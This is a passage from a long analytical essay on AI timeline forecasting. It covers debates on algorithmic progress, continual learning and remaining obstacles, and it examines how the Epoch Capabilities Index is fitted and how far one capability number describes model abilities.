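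Nesov accepts that cheaper computing compounds over many years, because every later model benefits from it, but he thinks most algorithmic gains last only a few years. Some stop working as models grow. For instance, a careful selection of training data can help a small model, but a larger model needs more data than the selection contains. Other gains still work but become irrelevant, such as post-training data that raises scores on one year's benchmarks. The gains that do compound are modest and come mostly from changes to the network's design. Nesov cites a comparison in which six years of refinements to the Transformer, tested on the same data, reduced the compute needed about 5-fold, or 1.3-fold a year. A rate of 3-fold a year would have reduced it more than 700-fold over the same period.

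He has suggested that progress of about 1.5-fold a year remains when a forecaster extrapolates across many orders of magnitude. Using 1.5 instead of 3 in the example from the first section, with training compute still growing 4-fold a year, increases the time to general AI from 4.6 years to 6.4.

Another participant in the same discussion agreed with the principle but doubted that it mattered much in practice. He thought that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress consists of methods that still outperform older ones at larger scales. His examples included the Transformer, a better balance between model size and data, and reinforcement learning for reasoning. He also cited comparisons by Epoch AI as evidence that gains can compound for at least three years. Some of these comparisons show efficiency rising about fourfold a year.

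Nesov replied that such comparisons are indirect. Nobody can use 2014 methods and a 2025 computing budget to train a model worth comparing with the best of 2025. A technique that lets a small new model match a large old one also doesn't improve frontier models unless they can use it and still need the improvement.

The two lists of examples hardly overlap. The reply relies on the field's best-known advances, and Nesov on routine work with data and post-training, so both could be right about their own cases. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* complicates both positions. It attributes most of the past decade's gain in pretraining efficiency to innovations that save more as compute grows, so they keep working at scale but have no fixed multiplier.

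If Nesov is right, the fruit argument counts against using one number to predict every ability, as well as against multiplying improvements together, which inflates the growth rate. Let C be training compute, and suppose that one tenfold improvement helps only with coding, another only with mathematics and a third only with writing. Each ability is then where 10 × C would have put it under the old methods. The forecaster multiplies the three improvements and gets 1,000 × C, although no ability has reached the level that much compute would have produced.

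### Ideas that nobody has had yet

In Nesov's example, every gain adds to something the farm is meant to grow. But Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher concerned with existential risk, doubts that progress on current methods is a good guide to how close general AI is. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he argues that people will first make it by combining some set of "significant ideas" about intelligence, such as gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training), search and universal computation. He thinks, though not very strongly, that the set is still incomplete. He put the chance of AGI within 10 to 15 years at 3% to 10% and his median arrival date at about 2075, and stressed that these numbers were little more than guesses.

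The researcher Carl Shulman observed that the field was scaling up compute four times as fast as it had for most of its history, and so was passing quickly through the range of inputs that general AI might need. Benson-Tilsen considers this argument valid if all the necessary inputs are growing. But he argues that one of them, original thinking about the nature of intelligence, is growing only a little, because many new researchers work on scaling and varying existing ideas. He adds that extra people do little to speed up a series of insights in which each depends on the one before.

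In a 2025 dialogue with the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, he argued that general intelligence probably needs several algorithmic ideas. A given computer system does not contain them by default, just as a pile of steel is not by default a bridge. He said there is no strong evidence that the field has all or most of these ideas, so forecasters should be quite uncertain about the date and spread their probability over many decades. He compared extrapolating from current systems to watching a carriage go from one horse to two, four and eight, and concluding that a horse-drawn carriage will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but only after people had invented several other technologies.

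Benson-Tilsen suggested how one might turn this into a model. If ideas arrive at random at a constant average rate, the waiting time until the kth idea follows what statisticians call an Erlang distribution. A forecaster who does not know k can average over several values. As an illustration, let one significant idea arrive every ten years on average, and give equal weight to needing one, two, three, four or five more:

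| Ideas still needed | Chance of having them within 10 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 95% |
| 2 | 26% | 80% |
| 3 | 8% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 35% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 18% |
| Unknown, equal weights | 20% | 57% |

This calculation does not include compute. A forecaster could add it by assuming that larger compute budgets speed up the arrival of ideas, but would then need to know by how much.

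The argument is against the assumption that general AI corresponds to some amount of total effective compute. If no amount of compute would have let the old methods match a new idea, the idea's compute-equivalent gain is infinite, and trends in past gains can't be used to predict when it will arrive. Forecasters in Cotra's tradition assume that some finite amount would be enough. Benson-Tilsen accepts this for a large enough imitation of evolution, but thinks that even setting one up would take significant new ideas.

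His claim that there is no strong evidence seems odd, given how much language models can do. He replies that people who saw impressive behaviour concluded that the models were surprisingly intelligent, but should also have concluded that the behaviour requires less intelligence than they had thought. When a person talks fluently about category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, it is safe to infer that they can recognise its structures in a new setting. He thinks this inference fails for a language model, because developers optimise models for tasks that are quick, easy to score and well represented in the training data.

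Demski agreed about many of the shortcomings, and his replies were about their implications. At the time of the dialogue, he found models good at textbook category theory but poor at applying it to anything new.

One of Demski's points concerned a whack-a-mole analogy that a third person had proposed. For every limitation a critic names, an optimist can suggest a fix, but the critic can always name another, so the optimist should expect obstacles nobody has thought of yet. Demski thought this worked as an argument about the safety of superintelligent AI, where the first unnoticed problem may be fatal. But researchers trying to make AI more capable can fail repeatedly and try again.

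Demski also worried that "creativity" would come to mean whatever AI had not yet managed, which he called a god-of-the-gaps argument. He thought current models were slightly creative and would become more so. On data, he cited BabyLM, a competition to train language models on about as much text as a person encounters, where entrants had matched GPT-2. Benson-Tilsen answered that GPT-2 was much worse than current models. Demski said this was unsurprising given the entrants' budgets, and that a few years earlier he would have predicted that so little data was not enough to reach even GPT-2's level.

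Benson-Tilsen and Demski came closest to a specific disagreement over whether training data contains the essential methods of thought in a form that near-future models could learn. Benson-Tilsen argued that training on mathematicians' published results would not teach the process of discovery, because those results leave out the failed attempts, half-formed combinations and small corrections that led to them. Demski accepted that much of this process goes unrecorded, but expected a gradual extension of current methods to recover it. He argued that as models get better at proving theorems by reasoning step by step, they will at some point have to invent abstractions to improve further.

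They also disagreed about what drove recent progress. Demski compared it to water rising behind a dam. Benson-Tilsen replied that the progress came from models imitating human writing, a source that was already fully tapped. Demski thought this progress would remove another barrier, because even a model with no originality could gather the scattered findings of AI research and implement them cheaply. He expected that to speed up the field a great deal.

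By the end, Demski had lowered his probability of superintelligence by 2030 from about 50% to about 30%. He put it at no more than 10% if the only change by July 2030 was in the size of training runs, which he estimated would be 568 times larger. So most of his 30% depended on new training techniques, perhaps one or two as important as reasoning models. He and Benson-Tilsen agreed that more compute alone would probably not be enough by then, but disagreed about how hard the remaining ideas would be to find.

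### Learning on the job

Benson-Tilsen admits that he cannot say exactly what is missing. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, names the ability to learn from practice. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he described spending more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated their work five out of ten, which he found impressive, but they did not improve as his human editors had. A user can rewrite the instructions or correct the model during a session, but when the session ends, the model loses most of what it learned.

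He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student written notes. However good the notes became, nobody would learn to play. He thought people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements, and less because of raw intelligence. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar role.

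In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he turned this into an argument about the companies' behaviour. He noted that they were paying for large numbers of practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that this work is pointless if models will soon learn such skills for themselves, and that general AI is not close if they won't.

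Companies could reply that it is cheaper to teach a skill once during training than to have every copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools, but thinks most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one workplace. He describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her this was a textbook problem that a developer could easily train a model to solve. Patel answers that her laboratory prepares slides in its own way. She also does a hundred such small tasks, which change from day to day, and he thinks training a separate model for each would cost more than it saved.

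If Patel is right, two models with equal effective compute can differ in an important ability. A developer can raise a model's test scores by buying expert examples of the tested tasks, but this does not make the model quicker to learn tasks that were left out. Patel's June 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, extends this objection to predicting every ability from one number. He estimates that a person encounters about 200 million words by adulthood, while developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, a gap of up to about a millionfold. He sees no clear evidence that models have become much better at learning from limited data in recent years.

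Larger models do need less data, so more compute might seem to solve the problem. Patel argues that it cannot, using a well-known formula for log loss from the Chinchilla study of how to balance model size against data:

loss = floor + A/N^p + B/D^q

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and A, B, p and q are constants. With the published values of p = 0.34 and q = 0.28, a model that balances size and data most efficiently has a size term equal to q/p, or 0.82, times its data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same loss. That reduces the data required by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten, which is very little compared with a gap of thousands to millions.

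The calculation shows that making current models bigger will not let them reach a given loss with a human amount of text. It is weaker evidence about how quickly a trained model can learn a new task, which is what matters at work. Cotra hoped that ordinary training, however inefficient, would produce a model that had acquired a better way of learning, and Patel's formula does not rule that out. Patel also agrees that inefficient training can still be profitable, since a company can spread the cost of teaching a skill over billions of sessions.

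Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, responded to the first essay by questioning whether learning on the job is a separate kind of ability. He suggests that people learn at work mostly by noticing whether something went well and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. Models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each attempt. Greenblatt calls both differences of degree and says AI is improving at both. If so, the ability to learn on the job might also rise with effective compute, from a much lower starting point.

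Kokotajlo, who expects faster AI research to supply this ability, commented that this was his only serious disagreement with Patel. He gave even odds that the ability would arrive by the end of 2028. Patel finds it implausible that automated research would come first. He argues that an automated researcher would have to solve a problem people have failed to solve for most of a century, and do so without the basic capacity to learn that children have. He expects early versions of continual learning fairly soon, and thought in December 2025 that the human level might take another 5 to 10 years.

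### How many obstacles are left

Patel says he would not be surprised if solving continual learning revealed another obstacle. Ege Erdil emphasized this possibility in a 2025 debate with Matthew Barnett, his colleague at Epoch AI, about when US economic growth would exceed 5% a year. Barnett expected it in 10 to 15 years, and Erdil in 30 to 35.

Barnett argued that AI had mastered games, then language, then mathematical reasoning, and that perhaps only one or two large areas remained. The main one was agency, the ability to carry out plans in the real world and adjust them when something goes wrong. He had watched AI systems get stuck in loops while using a web browser, but he thought large-scale reinforcement learning might fix this within a few years. AI had advanced quickly in the other areas once researchers found an approach that worked at scale.

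Erdil drew a different lesson from the same history. Those three advances came in a decade when compute grew by about nine orders of magnitude, or roughly three for each area. If the field could add only three more orders of magnitude by the end of the decade, it might master one more area, and that might be something like handling long documents rather than agency. He also suspected that more than two areas remained, because progress in one had often exposed a difficulty nobody had noticed.

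The rate of three orders of magnitude per area is very rough, because it depends on how the field is divided and treats the areas as equally hard. But the number of remaining areas still matters to a forecast. If five remain instead of two, Barnett could be right about how quickly AI masters each one and still be wrong about the date by decades.

Erdil used simple puzzles to argue that agency was a separate problem. In one, a model had to find a password in one of 16 numbered files, and was told that if a file was empty, all the lower-numbered files were empty too. The password must be in the last file, because if that file were empty, all the others would be too. Models that could recall obscure theorems opened files at random. Erdil saw no steady improvement in this kind of everyday judgement comparable to the improvement in mathematics. He also argued that evolution has shaped planning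 and movement for far longer than algebra, and may have produced solutions that are hard to reproduce. Barnett accepted that the failures were real but considered them an engineering problem.

Erdil therefore finds it hard both to predict agency from a total that tracks mathematics and to know how large a total the economy-wide endpoint requires. However, he had shortened his median estimate for AI that could do any remote job from about 40 years away to about 30, partly because AI had advanced in mathematics about twice as fast as he expected.

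### Which limits have fallen

Kokotajlo's general reply for the AI Futures Project, that supposed limits keep falling, made exceptions for continual learning and data efficiency, the same two weaknesses that Patel stresses. Enough time has passed to check some of the limits that people named between 2023 and 2025:

| Limit | Who named it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Erdil, who expected them to take longer | Overcome |
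| Proving new theorems without basic logical errors | Demski | Overcome |
| Software tasks that take a person 8 hours or more | A sceptical reader of Demski's dialogue | Overcome |
| Contributing original concepts to mathematics and science | Benson-Tilsen | Disputed |
| Learning on the job as a person does | Patel | Not overcome |
| Matching the models of 2025 with 300 times less data | Benson-Tilsen | No sign of it |

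The evidence in the first three rows favours Kokotajlo. Demski complained in 2025 that a model asked for a new proof would usually assume what it was supposed to show. In September 2026 OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Leading models now often complete tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and the reader in the third row had said that reliable software work at that length would change his mind about short forecasts. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

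Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers still update a model by retraining it on both its old material and the new. Data efficiency has not obviously improved either. Continual learning and data efficiency, the two limits Kokotajlo took seriously, have therefore also been the most persistent.

The disputed row is harder to judge. Thane Ruthenis, a sceptic about short forecasts, wrote after the Navier–Stokes result that all the mathematics AI had produced so far was "conceptually stale". He meant that the models had laboriously assembled known pieces by known methods, and that the results taught mathematicians little. He thought it telling that AI had solved a problem of that size before it had offered even a small new concept. AI has produced more major mathematics since he wrote, so his verdict may already be out of date. Demski had also warned about this kind of claim,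 since someone can always call a result stale afterwards. One reader who largely shared Ruthenis's view admitted that he found it hard to turn into predictions, and that he would probably have done badly at predicting in 2021 how far language models would get in mathematics and hacking.

Patel accepts that sceptics keep moving the goalposts, but argues that they are partly right to. He says that if he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. Researchers have since solved several of the problems he thought stood in the way, but most of that work is still not automated. He concludes that intelligence and jobs involve more than he had realised. The record Kokotajlo cites therefore suggests that AI tends to overcome the limits people name, but that people tend to miss some. A forecaster who considers only the first pattern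 will expect general AI soon after the last known limit is overcome.

The limits that fell also involved work a computer can check, by verifying a formal proof or running a program, which gives reinforcement learning a clear signal. Ruthenis builds his case on this. He thinks that adding parameters improves nearly everything, that examples written by experts improve the skill they illustrate, and that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks improves those tasks and may make others worse. If he is right, the same increase in effective compute contributes different amounts to progress toward general AI depending on which of these methods produced it.

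He also says it would undermine his position if enough reinforcement learning on mathematics produced new concepts, because models might then be able to do original work in any field, including the design of better AI. They would not need to be good at everything first, because original work on AI alone could lead to methods that generalise better.

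## Whether different abilities rise together

Ruthenis and Pachocki make opposite predictions about benchmark scores. Ruthenis thinks each kind of training improves only some abilities, so models should have different strengths depending on how their developers trained them. If Pachocki is right that all abilities have a common source, a model that beats another at mathematics should usually beat it at coding and office work too. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the most common summary of the relevant scores, and how it is built affects what it can show.

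### How the index is fitted

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. They give each model m a single capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is:

score(m, b) = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a steep slope, scores climb from near 0% to near 100% over a narrow range of capability.

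On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.09 and a slope of 4, GPT-4.5 should score 50%. GPT-5 is 0.56 higher, so it should score σ(4 × 0.56), or about 90%. GPT-4 is 0.49 lower, so it should score σ(4 × −0.49), or about 12%.

Fitting the index means running this calculation backwards, from scores to capabilities. A new model that scored 75% on the same benchmark would have a capability of 2.09 + (ln 3)/4, or about 2.36. Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so a computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared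 through other models that were scored on benchmarks from both sets, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other.

The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI now publishes a rescaled version in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

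The formula assumes that each model has a single overall capability level. Ho and colleagues chose this assumption for simplicity and say explicitly that it is not literally true. The evidence that abilities rise together is therefore how well the index fits the data, not the fact that the index exists.

### How much one number explains

The formula fits fairly well. It accounts for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. When Ho and colleagues used capability to predict the logarithm of METR's time horizon, it accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks.

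Different benchmarks tend to rank AI models in a similar order. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The median is 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding tests, and only a little lower, at 0.68, for pairs from different categories.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for further dimensions with principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first component captured about half the variation, and its main weights were all positive and of similar size. Human test scores show a similar pattern. Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that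 people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the first component of such tests typically captures 40% to 60% of the variation.

The second component was only just larger than random data would produce. It gave positive weight to computer use and office work, and negative weight to video, visual puzzles and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on computer use and office work, so the component, though small, probably reflects that choice.

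The method may somewhat overstate the first component. Many scores were missing, and the analysis filled each gap using the five most similar models, which tends to make models look more consistent than they are. Estimates of the number of dimensions also vary. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023, one of which found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and the other only one.

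A more direct challenge came in September 2026 from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group that wanted to put people on the same scale as models. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles like those in the ARC-AGI benchmark, and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions. Many models show the reverse pattern, and no single ranking of ability can fit both patterns. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) rates each model and each group of people on four abilities, which count in different proportions on each benchmark. Its predictions of scores left out of the fit were much more accurate than those of a one-ability version.

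The four abilities reach human levels at different times:

| Ability | Benchmarks that define it | Best models in late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate science questions, FrontierMath | Above every human group, including committees of experts |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance tasks | About level with skilled generalists; on trend to pass expert committees by mid-2027 |
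| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and visual puzzles | Above average people; on trend to reach domain experts in spring 2027 and pass top performers by mid-2028 |
| Legacy question answering | Older, mostly saturated tests | Unknown, since nobody had run these tests on frontier models |

These dates are fragile. The researchers had only 6% of the possible scores, about six per test-taker. Repeated runs produced different sets of abilities unless the researchers added assumptions, such as experts being at least as good as average people at everything. Even with those assumptions, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently. The study is good evidence that describing ability takes more than one number when people are included, but weaker evidence for these four abilities in particular.

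The puzzle row may already be out of date. People still led on fluid intelligence in August, but one of the tests that define it was close to saturated by November. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi relays results from that month in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on the test, ARC-AGI-2.

### Order without distances

A forecast requires knowing how far apart models are in capability and how fast they improve, as well as how they rank. Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But benchmark scores alone can't establish this, because the equal spacing comes from the method's built-in S-curve.

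To see why, replace every capability C with a new label X = e^C, and every difficulty D with Y = e^D. The formula becomes:

score = X^α / (X^α + Y^α)

Every predicted score is the same as before, so no benchmark result can favour one set of labels over the other. A logarithmic label, ln C, would work equally well for these models. The three versions give different pictures of the same history:

| Model | C | e^C | ln C |
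|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4.95 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 8.08 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 14.15 | 0.97 |

In the first version, the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is slightly larger than the step before it. In the second it is almost twice as large, and in the third it is slightly smaller. The same model is best in all three versions.

Two of the best-known graphs of AI progress track a capability index and models' time horizons. Ho and colleagues estimate that a model's time horizon in minutes is roughly e^(3.69 × C − 4.58), where C is its score on the index. Steady progress on the index therefore means exponential growth in time horizons. Someone who finds the index graph reassuring and the time-horizon graph alarming may be reacting to the choice of axis.

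Forecasters can still use the index. Ho and colleagues found that the best models had gained about 0.55 units a year along a roughly straight line, and a forecaster can extend that line as long as the endpoint is on the same scale. With the exponential labels, the same history would curve upwards, and a careful forecaster would extend the curve. Forecasters go wrong when they treat the unit itself as meaningful, for example by assuming that equal gains take equal effort, or that a steeper line must mean that AI is improving faster in general.

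The choice of benchmarks also distorts the index. Researchers build tests to tell current models apart, so they discard those that every model passes and rarely publish ones that every model will fail for years. If developers put more effort into mathematics and coding, and researchers respond with many new tests of those skills, the index will depend more on them. Models trained for those skills will then rise faster than they would have on the old mix of tests, so a real improvement in two skills could look like faster progress in all skills.

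Time horizons have a similar weakness near the top of their range. Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours.

### Equal scores, different models

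The index's formula predicts very low scores for any model whose ability is well below a benchmark's difficulty. Such a model can improve for some time with little change in its score before the score climbs quickly. AI's low scores on some tasks, which critics often cite, therefore do not show that those tasks need a separate ability.

The Remote Labor Index has followed this course. It consists of 240 real freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human judges count a project as automated if the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent automated 2.5% of projects at the benchmark's release in October 2025. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, with help from better software around the model, according to the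 Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

The 2.5% was at the bottom of an S-curve, so it did not show that models lacked some essential ability for freelance work. The ECI also does well here at predicting which models perform equally. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%, according to Anthropic's announcement, and they shared the top of the index in October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

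Evidence against a single ability has to take another form, such as two models with the same index score but very different results elsewhere. Epoch AI came across such a pair when it tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes giving models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, and grading them by the standards used for employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. Both were better at well-defined tasks such as data analysis than at open-ended ones. Fable 5.1, for instance, produced a cluttered chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch AI's house style.

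In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with the two models that led the index. Their index scores were roughly tied, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. No model met the employee standard on any task.

Between the two rounds, each developer's leading model rose by roughly 8 points on the index. Anthropic's also gained about 17 points on Epoch AI's work, while OpenAI's gained nothing. If the two rounds are comparable, similar gains on the index came with very different gains in useful work.

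The October test had only 11 tasks, though, so a 17-point difference in the average could come from just two tasks on which one model got nearly full marks and the other almost none. Early users' impressions do support the result. Several users thezvi quotes found GPT-6.2 Astra exceptional at hard mathematics, but he concludes that it is poor at working out what a user wants. These are anecdotes, and some users preferred Astra.

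The same models rank in a different order on other tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis runs GDPx, a test of 206 tasks in 11 fields that include law, biology and chip design. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but judged it bad at software engineering. So which of the two models is more capable depends partly on how much weight a test gives each field.

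Epoch AI's separate indexes for mathematics and software show roughly how large such differences are. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. Fable 5.1 scored 167 for software, despite a lower overall score. The pace that Ho and colleagues measured is about 13 to 16 points a year on the current scale, so the 6-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores equals about five months of progress. Among skills that have good benchmarks and that developers care about, the differences seem to amount to months of progress.

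The gap between models can be larger for skills that have had less attention. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 65.5% on a difficult coding benchmark, against 69.9% for Fable 5.2. On RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8% and Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%. Someone who knew only the coding scores would have expected a much closer result on RoboDojo.

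But RoboDojo also provides some of the better evidence for a common ability. Fable 5.1 scored only 27.6%, and the score more than doubled within one version. Anthropic says the newer model is much better at controlling robots, even in tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. If so, progress elsewhere carried over to robotics. It carried over far more in Anthropic's model than in OpenAI's, which suggests that how a model reaches a given level of ability matters as well as the level.

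### Benchmarks and work inside AI companies

The comparisons so far are between models, but the writer Ramez Naam compares tests with workplaces in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026). OpenAI and Google have both published how often AI succeeds at tasks their own staff give it, sorted by how long a person would need. From these figures, Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google.

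Forecasters often use a rule of thumb to convert index scores into time horizons. Naam calculates that it gives about 9 hours instead of 16 minutes for OpenAI, which is 33 times too long, and about 6 hours instead of 9 minutes for Google, which is 41 times too long.

Part of the gap arises because METR times capable programmers who are new to the task, while the companies' figures refer to people who know the work. Naam notes that an expert might be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for a factor of ten leaves a gap of about 3 to 4 times. The rest could come from the messiness of real work, where goals are unclear and one task depends on another, or from which tasks staff choose to hand over.

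If horizons double every seven months, a constant 33-fold gap would put work inside companies only about three years behind the benchmark, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's figure rose much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends predicted. If that continued, no fixed correction could turn a benchmark date into a date for real work. However, four months at one company is a short record, and a change in what staff ask AI to do could make the figure rise more slowly even as the models improve.

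Learning from experience, the ability that Patel considers essential, may be lagging too. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which tests whether models get better at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly. The first results suggested that models struggle to improve this way. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* rates Fable 5.2, the strongest public model, as almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but finds that it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

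### Why past correlation is weak evidence about the remaining abilities

Abilities can be strongly correlated across models even when they improve independently. Suppose every AI company has one team working on mathematics and another on writing, and the two teams share no work. Each skill improves by 10 points a year, and individual models vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 points. Across models released evenly over five years, the correlation between the two skills is about 0.96, because newer models are better at both. Across models released within the same six months, it is about 0.19.

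Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test will rank models that far apart in the same order. Rankings can differ much more between tests that cover only a year's releases. The correlation of 0.73 thus arises partly because newer models are better at most things and partly because some models are better than others of the same age, and only the second reason helps show that abilities share a source.

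Epoch AI's analysis of the components describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so developers can only improve everything together. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that are good at many things. The Claude component is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding did not also make Claude exceptional at mathematics. The companies' spending on practice environments, which Patel stressed, is also evidence for that world, though they might buy such environments even if the training carried over to many other tasks.

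In the contingent world, AI could still improve broadly for years, but only while developers kept funding work on each ability. An ability that nobody was working on, or that nobody knew how to train, would not improve, and forecasters could not predict this from benchmark averages.

The tests also leave out abilities that nobody can yet score easily. The index includes a test only if it gives a result between 0 and 1 and enough models have taken it. The ability to judge whether a year-long project was worth doing is hard to test this way, so the index contains almost no information about it. We can't assume that a correlation among existing tests extends to untested abilities, because models may have improved at the tested tasks due to how easy those tasks are to score.

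Abilities that improve together don't necessarily reach expert level at the same time. AI systems passed experts in scientific knowledge before they did in agentic work, though both abilities have been improving. A single unit of progress can accommodate this, but forecasters then have to base the requirement for general AI on the slowest necessary ability, and an average over many benchmarks doesn't show which one that is.

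An average also lets strengths make up for weaknesses. The formula in *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* does this by adding a test-taker's four abilities together. The paper also reports a test of an alternative in which a benchmark needs all of its skills at once, so a weak skill limits the score however strong the others are. That version never converged on an answer, and a compromise between the two predicted less well than simple addition. Models therefore seem able to offset a weakness with a strength on benchmarks, though the data are thin. This may be harder in jobs. Hong and colleagues point out that an employee's manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work in their October test, including those that met most of the requirements.

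### What would settle the question

Epoch AI proposes testing models on unusual tasks they have not been trained for and checking whether the results follow the general component. But outsiders do not know what developers put into training, so they cannot be sure which tasks are unusual. Tests also tend to attract attention when leading models do badly on them, which could bias the choice of tests towards those that make abilities look uneven.

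In a stronger version, researchers would choose the tests before seeing any results. They would pick a dozen abilities that general AI needs and current benchmarks neglect, such as learning an unfamiliar job over several weeks, and compare models of about the same age from different developers. If models with equal index scores did about equally well on the new tests, the deep world would be much more likely. If their results differed widely in ways that matched what each developer had trained for, the index would reflect past effort and be a poor guide to the neglected abilities.

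Developers could run a cleaner experiment because they control the training. A company would start with one model and raise its index score by the same amount in two ways, once with a larger pretraining run and once with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, then give both versions the neglected tests. On the single-quantity view, the two versions should differ by no more than two runs of the same recipe do. If the version trained on mathematics and code were clearly worse at learning a job, gains on the index would not be interchangeable, and forecasters would have to track how each gain was produced.

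## Whether algorithmic gains carry over to larger models and later years

Forecasters usually measure the pace of algorithmic progress on past models, then apply it to larger, future models. This works if an improvement saves as much compute in a large model as in a small one, and if new improvements keep arriving at the old pace. The usual estimation methods do not test either condition well.

### How researchers estimate the pace

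The simplest way to measure algorithmic gains is to pick a score, find models that reached it in different years, and see how quickly the compute they needed fell. The AlexNet figure in Cotra's report came from a study of this kind. Few language models have the same score, though, so the trend often depends on a few data points. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the saving would be about 240-million-fold.

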